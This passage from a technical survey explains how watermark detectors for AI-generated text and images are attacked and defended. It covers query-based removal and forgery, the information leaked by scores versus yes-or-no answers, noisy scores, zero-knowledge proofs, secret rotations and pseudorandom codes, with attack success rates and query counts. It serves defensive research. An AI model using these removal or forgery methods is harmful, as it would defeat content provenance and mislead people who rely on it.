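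Normally the company needs the text to look up the colours. With VOW, the user's computer disguises each combination x before sending it:

1. It converts x into an element H(x) of a mathematical group and raises it to a random secret power r.
2. The service raises the result to the power of its secret key s and returns H(x)^(rs), along with a proof that it used the right key.
3. The user's computer removes r by raising the result to the power 1/r. This leaves H(x)^s, which determines the colour.
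4. The user's computer counts the green combinations and applies the statistical test itself.

Because r is random, the service receives what looks like a random element regardless of the text, so it learns neither the text nor the verdict. VOW detected 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six out of a million unmarked ones.

The tests described above can't work on private queries, because counting queries near the boundary requires their scores, and looking for lines or similar inputs requires the queries' content. *VOW* acknowledges this conflict between privacy and monitoring. The service can still see how many combinations a user submits, from which account and at what times.

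Those traces help somewhat against forgery. An honest user sends all the combinations in a text at once, while a forger who builds a text with the detector's help has to wait for answers before choosing the next words. In the VOW experiments, forging a text with 300 combinations took about 450 exchanges, and all 1,000 forged texts passed as marked. A service could limit the number of exchanges per account, although forgers could again use several accounts. The limit would help less against removal, because a single ordinary check gives the user the colour of every combination in the text.

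## Limiting what each answer reveals

Most people who check a text with *VOW* only want to know whether it carries a watermark, not the colour of every combination. Any further detail also helps an attacker, so a detector could return only what honest users need. This reduces what an attacker learns from each query without changing the watermark or keeping a record of queries.

### What different answers give away

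If a detector has K possible answers, one query reveals at most log₂ K bits. The table compares five kinds of answer for the 512 by 512 image.

| Answer | Most bits per query | Where a small change can affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 1 with four decimals | 13.3 | Almost anywhere |
| Score from 0 to 1 with one decimal | 3.5 | Near any of ten rounding edges |
| "Marked", "not marked" or "not confident" | 1.6 | Near either of two edges |
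| "Marked" or "not marked" | 1 | Near the decision boundary |
| "Marked" or "not marked" for each of 64 segments | 64 | Near the boundary of any segment |

In the four-value example from the first section, an attacker needed four queries to find the pattern's four signs from yes-or-no answers. If the detector returns exact scores, an attacker who already knows the original score needs only one query. Adding 1, 2, 4 and 8 to the four values raises the score from 1.25 to 4.00, so the signed changes must add up to 4 × 2.75 = 11. Only +1 − 2 + 4 + 8 gives 11, so the signs are +, −, + and +.

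Rounding removes some of this information. If the detector rounds to whole numbers, it returns 1 and then 4, and the sum could be 9, 11, 13 or 15. The attacker still learns that the last two signs are positive, but can't determine the first two. Changes four times as large would reveal all four signs again.

Rounding works better on a real image because pixels have a limited range. Changing one pixel of the 512 by 512 image moves the score by at most about 0.001, which rounding to one decimal usually hides. The attacker then has to find an image whose score is about to round up or down. There is always one nearby, because the rounding edges are only 0.1 apart. These edges are all parallel to the decision boundary and reveal the same pattern. The attacker can even use only strongly marked images, which a test that counts queries near the detection threshold would not flag.

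Adding a "not confident" answer gives the detector two boundaries instead of one. Suppose the detector gives this answer for scores between 0.36 and 0.56. An attacker who wants "not marked" must now change the image slightly more, as with a fractal boundary. But the upper boundary is just as sharp as the old one and closer to the marked image, so the attacker can conveniently use it to learn the watermark pattern.

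A map of marked segments can reveal the most, because an attacker can test a change in every segment with one query. With 64 segments, this could cut the number of queries by a factor of 64.

### The price of finding the boundary

If a detector returns a precise score, an attacker who changes one pixel can tell with one query whether the change brought the image closer to the boundary. If the detector returns only yes or no, the attacker has to measure the distance to the boundary with a binary search, which takes about ten queries for a precision of one part in a thousand, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

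Testing every pixel of the 512 by 512 image this way takes about 262,000 queries if the detector returns scores and 2.6 million if it answers only yes or no. At the later BOWS limit of 5,000 queries a day, the attack would take 52 days with scores and almost a year and a half with yes-or-no answers. The gap can be smaller if the boundary is flat and the attacker only needs the signs of the pattern, because one yes-or-no query per pixel may then be enough, as in the four-value example.

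### How scores help attackers of text watermarks

Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, measured what a public scoring service would give away. One of the three watermarks they tested divides tokens into green and red, like the one in *VOW*. Its detector counts the green tokens g in a text of l tokens and calculates

z = (g − γl) / √(γ(1 − γ)l)

where γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance, here one half. The detector classifies a text as marked if z is above 4.

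The removal attack used the scores to favour unmarked tokens among the language model's five most likely tokens at each position. When half of all tokens are green, at least one of the five is red, or unmarked, about 97% of the time, so the attacker rarely has to choose an odd word. The forgery attack favoured marked tokens in text from the attacker's own model. With Llama-2-7B, removal succeeded on 96% to 100% of texts and forgery on 85% to 98%, depending on the watermark. Both took fewer than three queries per token, or at most about 600 for a text of 200 tokens. For the green–red watermark, removal lowered the median z to 1.43 and left the text about as fluent as before.

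*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, October 2026) compared attackers who received different kinds of answer. It used 1,000 texts for each of the attackers' goals and set the false-alarm rate to one in a thousand. The attackers either rephrased the whole text or replaced up to 10% of it word by word. The paper's table includes a green–red watermark and Gumbel-max, in which the key assigns random numbers to the possible next tokens and the model uses them to choose one.

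| Attack | Watermark | Success without a detector | With yes or no | With a score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | Gumbel-max | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by rephrasing | Green–red | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Removal by word edits | Gumbel-max | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Removal by word edits | Green–red | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | Gumbel-max | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
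| Forgery by rephrasing | Green–red | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Forgery by word edits | Gumbel-max | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Forgery by word edits | Green–red | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Attackers could forge watermarked text when the detector returned a score for each token, but their success stayed close to chance when it returned only yes or no. A single p-value for the whole text (the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high) revealed nearly as much as the token scores, because an attacker can estimate a token's score from how the p-value changes when that token is present. Withholding token scores therefore achieves little if the service still publishes a precise overall score.

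The yes-or-no results probably understate the danger, because these attackers used the answers only to decide when to stop. They chose words at random, or tried increasingly free paraphrases, until the detector no longer detected the watermark. A sensitivity attack would also use answers near the detection boundary to learn which words carry the watermark. This is harder with text than with images, since a word can't change by an arbitrarily small amount, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

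### Adding noise to scores

Pang and colleagues propose publishing scores with added noise, based on differential privacy. Statisticians use this method to publish facts about a group while hiding the contribution of any one person. Here it hides the effect of any one token. For two texts x and x′ that differ in one token, and any set S of possible answers, the method requires

Pr[answer to x is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[answer to x′ is in S] + δ

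A small ε means that each possible answer has almost the same probability for both texts, so an attacker can learn little from an answer about which text produced it. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions.

The amount of noise depends on how far one token can move the score. In the green–red scheme, the h tokens before each token help determine its colour, so replacing one token can change up to h + 1 colours and move z by at most

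Δ = (h + 1) / √(γ(1 − γ)l)

With h = 1, γ = ½ and 200 tokens, the largest effect of a single token, Δ, is 0.28. The service adds Gaussian noise in proportion to σΔ, where the designer chooses σ. If the noise's standard deviation is exactly σΔ, it is 1.13 when σ = 4.

The privacy budget is the total ε that the service allows. Every answer with fresh noise uses up part of it, because an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. Averaging k answers divides the noise by √k, so 100 answers reduce it tenfold. The table shows the result for σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. In the last column, the attacker knows the true score is one of two equally likely values that differ by Δ, and guesses which.

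| Answers averaged | Noise left in z | Total ε | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.9 | 55% |
| 16 | 0.28 | 4.4 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 13 | 89% |
| 400 | 0.06 | 33 | 99% |

At ε = 0.9, the probabilities of an answer can differ by a factor of about 2.5. At ε = 13, the factor is over 400,000, so this setting gives hardly any protection.

To prevent averaging, the service uses a secret key to calculate the noise from the text itself, like the seeded random band in the Philips patent. It has the same weakness as the patent's method, since an attacker could average over many different texts that contain the same pair of tokens. Pang and colleagues don't work out how much of the budget such queries would use.

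In Pang and colleagues' test on the green–red watermark with Llama-2-7B, the noise reduced forgery success from 98% to 0%, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. With the other watermarks and a second language model, forgery succeeded around 20% of the time or less. However, the attacker used the same method as before. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could replace several tokens at once so that the change exceeds the noise, although this would take many more queries.

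The noise in the detector's scores was less effective at preventing watermark removal. An attacker who can't interpret the scores chooses almost at random among likely tokens, and this alone weakens a watermark that depends on the model choosing green tokens.

Although the noise lowers accuracy by only one point, it makes false alarms much more common. Without noise, the z-score of unmarked text has a standard deviation of about 1, so it exceeds the threshold of 4 in about one in 32,000 texts. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.13 raises the z-score's standard deviation to 1.51 and the false alarm rate to about one in 250. The service could restore the original rate by raising the threshold to about 6, but it would then miss more texts with weak watermarks.

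### Why yes or no is still enough

The main objection to limiting what each answer reveals is that the blind Newton attack works with only yes-or-no answers. Comesaña and Pérez-González tested it on the BOWS watermark and found that an attacker can stop early by accepting a slightly worse image. Measuring the slope of the boundary for only 4,096 of the 262,144 pixels was enough to remove the mark from all three images while keeping image quality above 40 dB. At ten queries per measurement, that takes about 41,000 queries, or eight days at 5,000 a day.

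Other attacks that use only yes-or-no answers need far fewer queries. Comesaña and Pérez-González report that John Earl removed the BOWS watermark at about 35 to 38 dB with slightly more than 1,500 queries. His attack concentrated on changes that people were unlikely to notice. Withholding scores can therefore make an attack require more queries, but it can't prevent one.

Yes-or-no answers leave the attacker less sure of the result, because they don't show how far past the boundary an image lies. When a reviewer copied the attacked images out of Comesaña and Pérez-González's paper, the detector found the watermark again. The researchers reproduced this with two of the three images and attributed it to slight blurring from the copying, which weakened the attacker's changes more than it weakened the mark. An attacker can guard against this by going further past the boundary, but that damages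 the image more.

### Zero-knowledge detection

A service can limit its output further by proving that its verdict is correct without revealing anything about how it reached it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) presents this as one response to the problem that letting outsiders detect a watermark gives them information they can use to remove or forge it. Zero-knowledge detection works roughly as follows:

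1. The owner publishes a commitment to the secret key, such as a cryptographic hash. This ties the owner to one key without revealing it.
2. The owner runs the detector on an item.
3. The owner returns the verdict with a mathematical proof that the detector gives this verdict for this item and the committed key.
4. The user checks the proof, and learns nothing about the key beyond what the verdict implies.

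*PVMark* (2025) gives proofs of this kind for several text watermarks, including a green–red scheme and SynthID-Text. The commitment also stops a company from disowning a harmful text by running the detector with a different key.

Zero-knowledge detection keeps the proof from leaking the key, but it doesn't stop oracle attacks. By definition, users learn nothing from a zero-knowledge proof that they couldn't have worked out from the verdict alone, so an attack that uses only verdicts works just as well with the proof as without it. Tondi and colleagues make the same point about the blind Newton attack.

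Earlier zero-knowledge watermark detectors used a simple correlation, which sensitivity attacks easily defeat. In *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Watermark Detection with Improved Robustness to Sensitivity Attacks*, Troncoso-Pastoriza and Pérez-González (2008) replaced it with a detector based on a more flexible statistical model of the signal, and devised proofs for the absolute values and square roots it requires. The new detector resisted sensitivity attacks better in their experiments. This improvement came from the new detection function, not from the zero-knowledge proof.

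### What honest users lose

A detector that reports only a verdict gives the same answer for very different images. In the 512 by 512 example, images with scores of 0.00 and 0.45 both fall below the threshold of 0.46. Only about two in a million ordinary unmarked images score 0.45 or higher, so the second image is much more likely to be a marked picture that somebody has compressed or edited. A journalist who saw its score would investigate further, but one who saw only "not marked" would have no reason to.

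Users also have to accept the service's choice of threshold. A university considering disciplinary action may want a false-alarm rate of one in a million, while a moderator deciding which posts to read first could accept one in a thousand. With a p-value, each could choose a suitable threshold and weigh the result against other evidence.

Without a map, someone checking a partly AI-generated document can't tell which parts carry the mark. This matters less when the map would be unreliable. If the example detector tested each quarter of the image separately at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, it would miss the mark in more than a third of marked quarters, because each score would be based on fewer pixels.

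A plain "marked" result can also mislead people about altered text. Pang and colleagues had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in watermarked passages to make them false or reverse their meaning. The detector still classified 94% of the altered passages as marked. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) addresses this by embedding two marks, one that survives edits and one that edits easily break. Its detector returns "intact" if it finds both, "tampered" if it finds only the sturdy one, and "no watermark" if the sturdy one is missing. A reader learns much more from these results than from a yes or no, but an attacker gains a second boundary to explore, where the result changes from "intact" to "tampered".

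## Hiding the boundary with secret keys and proving that it stays hidden

An attacker with enough answers can find a detector's boundary, even if the detector answers only yes or no. Encryption has a similar problem, since attackers can often study how a system responds to inputs they choose. Cryptographers state exactly what these attackers may do, then prove that anyone who succeeds without the secret key could also solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe is intractable. Some watermark researchers want to hide a detector's boundary with a secret key and prove in the same way that the detector's answers don't reveal it. Randomised smoothing also comes with a proof, but its guarantee depends on how much the attacker changes the input rather than on a secret key. The most developed designs that use a key are for image generators.

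### Putting a mark in the starting noise

A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, begins with a list of random numbers called the starting noise. It refines this list in a series of steps guided by the user's prompt, and another network turns the result into a picture. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 the list has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A detector can run this process approximately in reverse to estimate the starting noise from a finished picture, without knowing the prompt.

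Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, put the watermark in the signs of these numbers:

zᵢ = cᵢ · |yᵢ|

Here y is ordinary random noise, c is a secret sequence of +1s and −1s, and z is the starting noise the model uses. The signs of ordinary noise are like coin tosses. If c also looks like coin tosses, z looks like ordinary noise, so the pictures made from it look like ordinary pictures.

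But c can't be truly random, because the detector has to recognise it despite errors from the backward process and any editing. Gunn and colleagues therefore use a pseudorandom error-correcting code, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced in 2024. Like an ordinary error-correcting code, it adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can repair damage, but only someone with the key can notice the redundancy.

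The key is a list of secret checks, each of which names a few positions in the sequence. If −1 counts as the bit 1, a valid codeword has an even number of 1s in the positions named by almost every check. A random sequence passes only about half of the checks. If editing flips each bit of a perfect codeword with probability p, and each check names t positions, the share of checks it still passes is

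½ + ½(1 − 2p)ᵗ

Gunn and colleagues used three positions per check (t = 3). With 16,000 checks, a random sequence passes 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. A codeword with 30% of its bits flipped passes 53.2%, which is eight standard deviations higher and easy to detect. With 40% flipped, it passes 50.4%, which is hard to tell from chance. Checks with more positions are harder for an attacker to find, but the code then tolerates fewer errors.

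Gunn and colleagues prove that the watermark is undetectable if the code is pseudorandom. This means that no efficient program without the key can tell the watermarked generator from the ordinary one, even after requesting many pictures, except with an advantage that shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every c as the length n of the code grows. The watermark therefore can't noticeably reduce picture quality by any measure that a computer can calculate efficiently. They also trained a neural network on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures. Its guesses on new pictures were right half the time, whereas it learned to recognise every other watermark they tested.

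### Undetectable marks can still be removable

Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking*, found that an undetectable mark may still be easy to remove. An attacker who knows that a picture is marked doesn't need to recognise the codeword, because its signs are the same as those of the starting noise, which the attacker can estimate by running the model backwards. The detector fails once enough signs have flipped, and the numbers closest to zero need the smallest change to flip. The attacker can therefore work out the shortest way across the boundary from each picture without ever querying the detector.

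They measured the size of a change by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The starting noise has a length of about √16,384 = 128. They report that flipping 5% of the signs this way takes a change up to 15 times smaller than with random noise. The formulas for normally distributed values give a somewhat smaller advantage, with lengths of about 2 for this method and 20 for random noise. To flip 25%, the lengths are 23 and 128.

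The attack also worked on finished pictures, though less reliably. When the attacker had to estimate the starting noise without the prompt, a change of length 8 removed the mark from 31% of 100 pictures, compared with 3% for random noise of the same length. The attacked pictures closely resembled the originals.

### A secret rotation

Lee and colleagues defend the detector by rotating the starting noise with a secret matrix A before the model uses it. The detector estimates the noise from the picture, reverses the rotation and reads the signs as before. A rotation preserves lengths, and rotated normal noise is still normal noise, so the pictures look no different.

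Suppose the starting noise has only two dimensions and is (3, 0.1). An attacker can see that the second number is close to zero and will change sign if lowered by slightly more than 0.1. After a secret rotation by 50 degrees, the attacker sees (1.85, 2.36). The boundary is still only 0.1 away, but the attacker can't tell from these numbers which direction it is in. In two dimensions the attacker could try a few angles, but in 16,384 dimensions a random direction is almost certainly a bad one.

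From the detector's side, any change the attacker makes is turned by an unknown rotation, so it looks like random noise of the same length. Lee and colleagues prove that no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than someone who adds such noise. The proof is by contradiction, since an attacker who did better could be used to distinguish the pseudorandom code from true randomness.

The theorem requires that the matrix be drawn uniformly from all such matrices, that the watermark be undetectable, and that the detector be what Lee and colleagues call well-behaved, meaning that it accepts everything within a certain number of sign flips of the codeword. Without the last condition, a designer could build in a back door, for example by making the detector return "not marked" whenever the change looks like the sum of two other marked samples. An attacker could then remove the mark with a tiny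 change despite the rotation.

The matrix for Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 16,384², or about 268 million, entries. It takes up 1.07 GB and adds 1.1 seconds, or about 8.5%, to the time it takes to generate an image.

The theorem covers an attacker who can collect marked pictures but cannot query the detector. Lee and colleagues suggested that an attacker who also saw the detector's results on randomly altered samples might learn something about the secret rotation.

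### Recovering the rotation with batched queries

In October 2026, Lee and Chang confirmed the suspicion. They recovered the rotation from the detector's yes-or-no answers to a single batch of d² queries, where d is the number of values in the starting noise. For d = 16,384, that is about 268 million queries. The work took about 23 hours on five GPUs.

Lee and Chang measured success by the average alignment between the recovered and true directions, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.008. At d = 16,384, the average was 0.987 when the detector tolerated flips in 1% of the signs, 0.915 at 10% and 0.871 at 30%. Every recovered direction scored above 0.85, a common standard for good recovery. Lee and Chang also argue, from a known statistical result, that any efficient attack of this kind needs on the order of d² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

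That is a lot of queries, and the experiment ran them faster than they would run in practice. It handled more than 3,000 a second, which is possible only if the detector accepts lists of numbers directly. Generating a picture for each query, at 2.5 seconds apiece, would take one GPU about 21 years, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines. The larger problem is that the rotation never changes, so once somebody has recovered it, removing the mark from any later picture is as easy as it was without the defence.

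Similarly, a cipher can be safe against someone who only sees encrypted messages but fail against someone who can first have messages of their choice decrypted.

### A new rotation for every picture

Lee and Chang's remedy borrows from hybrid encryption, in which a long-term key protects a fresh key for each message. The generator uses a different rotation for every picture and hides the information needed to reverse it in the picture itself. It divides the starting noise into a "seed half" and a "check half" of d/2 numbers each, then works as follows:

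1. It draws a random seed r for the new picture.
2. It encodes r with the pseudorandom code, which gives the signs for the seed half.
3. It computes the signs for the check half from r, using a keyed function whose output looks random to anyone without the key.
4. It draws ordinary random noise and gives it these signs. The result is X₁ for the seed half and X₂ for the check half.
5. It generates a one-time rotation B from r and applies it to the check half only.
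6. It applies the long-term rotation A to everything, so the model receives Y = (X₁, X₂B) · A.

The detector estimates Y from the picture and reverses A, which makes the seed half readable. It decodes the seed half to get r, uses r to regenerate B, and reverses B. It then counts how many signs in the check half differ from the expected ones. If few enough differ, it outputs "marked".

A query can fail because of errors in either half. If errors in the seed half affected the answers, an attacker could gradually learn about A, as before. Lee and Chang prevent this by making the seed half more tolerant. Suppose decoding fails when more than a share τ₁ of the signs in the seed half have flipped, or more than τ₂ in the check half. The design requires

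τ₁ − τ₂ > √(ln d · ln ln d / d)

which is about 0.037 for d = 16,384. An attacker who doesn't know the rotations can't aim at one half at first, so a change flips nearly the same share of signs in both. The check half then always fails first, and the answer depends only on a rotation that the generator will never use again.

For pictures that carry a 512-bit message, Lee and Chang estimated τ₁ at 0.31 and τ₂ at 0.26. If both thresholds were perfectly sharp, the seed half would fail alone in fewer than one in a trillion queries. But the estimates are the highest flip rates at which all 1,000 test copies still decoded. A thousand successes can't rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, which matters if an attacker sends millions of queries. The check half may also sometimes decode beyond 0.26. This last problem doesn't arise with a plain yes-or-no watermark, because the detector counts differences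 up to a fixed limit.

When Lee and Chang tried their recovery attack on the new scheme, the alignment never rose above 0.01, which is close to guessing.

### The theorem and its factor of √2

The proof describes a game. The attacker receives marked and unmarked samples of starting noise, sends one batch of queries and sees the answers. Only then does the attacker receive a new marked sample and return an altered version of it. Succ(𝒜, ε) is the probability that attacker 𝒜 removes the mark with a change no longer than ε. For every efficient attacker, Lee and Chang prove that

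Succ(𝒜, ε) − Succ(noise, √2 · ε) ≤ negl(λ)

The second term is the success rate of someone who adds random noise of length √2 · ε. The right-hand side is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter λ, roughly the length of the keys, grows. So the attacker does at most negligibly better than someone adding random noise about 41% longer than ε.

The factor of √2 comes from the division into halves. The long-term rotation determines which directions belong to each half, and the proof allows for an attacker who has learned this division. Such an attacker can put a change of length ε entirely into one half. Random noise of length ε spreads out evenly, so by Pythagoras's theorem it puts only ε/√2 into each half. To put ε into both, it needs a total length of √(ε² + ε²) = √2 · ε. Within a half, the attacker still doesn't know the signs, so the change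 has the same effect there as random noise. Lee and Chang show that the factor can't be smaller.

The table gives the approximate lengths needed to defeat a detector that tolerates flips in up to 25% of the signs, calculated for d = 16,384 and ignoring errors in running the model backwards.

| Watermark and attacker | Length of change needed |
|---|---|
| Any of these watermarks, random noise | 128 |
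| Signs visible, attacker flips the smallest values | 23 |
| Fixed rotation, attacker without detector access | 128 |
| Fixed rotation, attacker has recovered it exactly | 23 |
| New rotation for each picture, attacker with batched queries beforehand | 91 |

The proof first substitutes a truly random component for each random-looking one. It then replaces each substitute with the real component and shows that an attacker who noticed the difference would have broken the pseudorandom code, the keyed function or the generator of random rotations.

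### Picture quality, robustness and cost

Lee and Chang generated 10,000 pictures from 100 prompts to check the effect on quality. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a collection of pictures differs from a reference collection, so lower is better. The distance was 63.80 for their watermark, 63.74 for Gunn and colleagues' and 63.46 with no watermark. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated measurements. The pictures also matched their prompts about equally well.

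The next table shows the share of 100 marked pictures that the detector recognised after ordinary damage and the share from which it recovered a 512-bit message. Stable Diffusion XL is a larger model with 65,536 starting values. Noise levels are on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the highest corresponds to a PSNR of about 20 dB.

| Damage | SD 2.1, mark recognised | SD 2.1, message recovered | SD XL, mark recognised | SD XL, message recovered |
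|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 99% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 93% | 91% | 94% | 93% |
| Noise, 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise, 0.05 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise, 0.10 | 96% | 92% | 98% | 94% |

The mark also survived an attack that adds noise to a picture's internal representation and has a diffusion model reconstruct the picture.

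The defence performed as the theorem predicts against the 2025 attack on small values. The attack and random noise each removed 1% of the yes-or-no marks with a change of length 10, and 8% with a change of length 30. For pictures with 512-bit messages, the attack removed 19% at length 30 and noise removed 17%, a difference of two pictures. However, this attack assumes that the signs are visible, so an informed attacker wouldn't use it here. A harder test would have used an attacker who knew the two halves and put the whole change into one of them, but only the proof supports the claim of protection in that case.

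With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the scheme needs about 1.3 GB of memory, adds 0.1 seconds to the 2.5 seconds it takes to generate a picture, and adds 0.2 seconds to detection. Memory use and added time grow roughly with the square of d. With Stable Diffusion XL, which has a larger d, the scheme needs about 20 GB, adds 1.2 seconds to the 7.3 seconds it takes to generate a picture, and adds 1.9 seconds to detection.

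Detecting any of these watermarks also requires running the model backwards. If that takes as long as generating a picture, a service that checks a billion pictures a day with Stable Diffusion 2.1 would need about 29,000 GPUs for this step.

### What the theorem doesn't cover

In the game, the attacker has to finish querying before the target picture arrives. The theorem therefore covers attacks on future pictures that use what the attacker learned earlier, but not queries about the target itself. An attack like Gesny and Giboulot's, which used 2,000 yes-or-no queries on a single picture, breaks the game's rule and also bases each query on earlier answers.

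Lee and Chang leave sequential queries as an open problem but outline how an attack might use them. The one-time rotation stays the same for all queries about one picture, so an attacker could recover it first. Later queries could then avoid the check half and affect only the seed half, exposing errors there that the detector would otherwise never reveal. With enough of these queries, the attacker could probably approximate the long-term rotation too. This still takes on the order of (d/2)² queries, or about 67 million, and rate limits slow down a sequential attack more than a batched one. Lee and Chang think a secure scheme would probably have to do without any long-term rotation, but the detector would then need another way to find out which rotation a picture used.

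The theorem also limits changes to the starting noise, which can differ greatly in size from the changes people see in the pixels. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, cropped and resized pictures that carried Gunn and colleagues' watermark. The pictures looked intact, but about half of the signs in the recovered noise had flipped, and the decoder could no longer recover the codeword.

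A better code would not have helped, because when each bit has an even chance of flipping, the result is a random sequence that contains no trace of the original. Francati and colleagues prove that no binary code can reliably survive an attacker who may change more than half of its bits, and that for an alphabet of q symbols the limit is a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols. If the recovered noise is unrelated to the original, the difference between them has a length of about 181. That is far more than the lengths Lee and Chang tested, even though a viewer would hardly notice the crop. They tested compression and noise but not cropping, and a secret rotation can't restore signs that the crop has already scrambled.

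Finally, the method works only for someone who controls how the picture is generated. A photographer can't use it on an existing photograph, and a person who runs an open model at home can avoid the watermark by starting from ordinary noise. Gunn and colleagues note that marks added after generation can't be undetectable in the same sense without further assumptions, because anyone who has the original picture can compare it with the marked one.

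### Codes that stay robust when attackers can query the decoder

Cryptographers have also studied queries to the code itself, and their proofs for this case cover sequential queries. The first guarantees for pseudorandom codes assumed that errors are independent of any codeword the attacker has seen. This assumption can hide serious weaknesses. For example, a designer could modify a good watermarked language model to omit the watermark whenever the prompt is watermarked. Random editing would remove the watermark no more easily than before, but an attacker could get unwatermarked text by submitting one answer as the next prompt.

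*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) proves that a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's code is adaptively robust. Even an attacker who has the key for making codewords, but not the key for decoding them, can't find a change that makes the decoder fail while flipping less than a share δ of the bits. If the decoder only has to detect a codeword, δ can be anything below one half. If it also has to tell a 0 from a 1, δ must be below one quarter. This is because two unrelated codewords, one for each message, agree in about half of their positions, so an attacker can construct a sequence that differs from each in only about a quarter, and no decoder could give the right answer for both.

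For attackers who can query both the encoder and the decoder, Alrabiah and colleagues compare the real code with an ideal one. The ideal encoder returns a new random codeword for each message and keeps a list of them. The ideal decoder has no secret checks and only compares each query with the list. It returns the message if the query differs from a stored codeword in at most a fraction δ of the bits, and otherwise reports that there is no message. A code is ideal if no efficient attacker can tell the real system from this one, whatever queries they make and in whatever order. The real decoder's answers then reveal nothing useful about the key, because an attacker could predict them from the codewords already seen.

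An ordinary decoder doesn't meet this standard because it is too robust. It sometimes recognises sequences with more than a share δ of their bits flipped, and whether it does so depends on its secret checks. Alrabiah and colleagues give it a sharp limit:

1. The encoder draws a random seed. With a secret key, it computes an authentication tag from the seed and the message, along with all the other random choices that encoding requires.
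2. It encodes the seed, the message and the tag together.
3. The decoder reads all three and checks the tag, which an attacker can't forge.
4. It repeats the encoding to rebuild the original codeword exactly, then counts the differences. It returns the message only if they are within the limit.

The construction works for any δ below one quarter. It tolerates flipped bits but not inserted or deleted ones, which suits images because their starting noise always has the same length. Text would need a construction that also tolerates insertions and deletions, since editors add and remove words.

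An ideal code protects its key but, unlike a rotation, doesn't hide the boundary. Its guarantee is measured in flipped bits, and flipping the right bits takes only a small change to the picture. With Gunn and colleagues' watermark, an attacker who has a marked picture can flip a quarter of the signs with a change of length 23, without sending any queries. Adding a fixed rotation would hide the signs at first, but the attacker could still learn from the detector's answers when the number of flips passes the limit, and Lee and Chang's recovery attack needs only that information. Lee and Chang's scheme hides the signs from batched queries, and ideal codes protect the decoding key from sequential ones, but neither result gives both protections.

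All these guarantees also depend on the underlying problems being hard at the sizes people use. Alrabiah and colleagues assume that learning parity with noise is hard, which means finding a secret string of bits from many equations about it when some of the equations are wrong. They need a strong form of this assumption, in which the problem defeats even attackers whose computing time grows like 2 to the power of √λ. The assumption describes what happens as codes become longer, and the codes used in practice can be far less secure than it suggests. For example, a sequence of 16,384 bits has only about 730 billion possible checks of three positions, few enough for a computer to go through. Gunn and colleagues warn against using their scheme with these settings where undetectability is critical.

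In *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that detecting the image watermark without the key takes fewer than 2⁴⁶ operations, while cryptographers usually aim for 2¹²⁸. A newer family of codes also falls short of that target on short texts. In *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking*, Liu and Sakzad (2026) calculate that their attack needs between 2²⁹ and 2⁵⁸ marked responses of 300 words, and that reaching 2¹²⁸ takes responses of roughly 1,000 to 4,400 words, depending on the language model.

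Lee and Chang use Gunn and colleagues' implementation of the code. Lee and Chang's rotations hide the signs used in Wang and colleagues' attacks, so the attacks may not work directly on the new scheme. But the √2 theorem assumes that the code is secure, so it guarantees nothing if someone breaks the code.

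## Whether a detector open to the public can be protected

No defence described so far covers every kind of query, so a company that runs a detector also has to decide who may use it. Some companies let anyone use their detector, because a watermark is of little use to people who can't check for it. Others allow only organisations they have vetted, because any detector that answers queries can help an attacker. The law in Europe and California now favours public access, with exceptions.

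### The case for each side

Most people who need to know whether a video is AI-generated are members of the public who come across it. If only experts can run the detector, everyone else has to wait until an expert chooses to check the video. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) likewise recommends that the general public be able to use a company's detector if they may see its AI-generated content.

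A public detector also lets outsiders check what a company tells them. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, software developers asked whether the text they bought from Google's models carried a watermark. Google replied that it didn't, but a later reply corrected this. The developers couldn't test either answer, because Google has no public detector for the watermark in this text. Several of them needed the answer to comply with EU law.

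The case for vetting users is that the company then knows whom to cut off or sue when something looks suspicious. An honest user usually needs one answer about a picture, while an attacker may need thousands. If the watermark depends on one long-term secret, an attacker who learns it can use it on everything the company has ever marked, and the company can't re-mark files already in circulation. Google had put SynthID in more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

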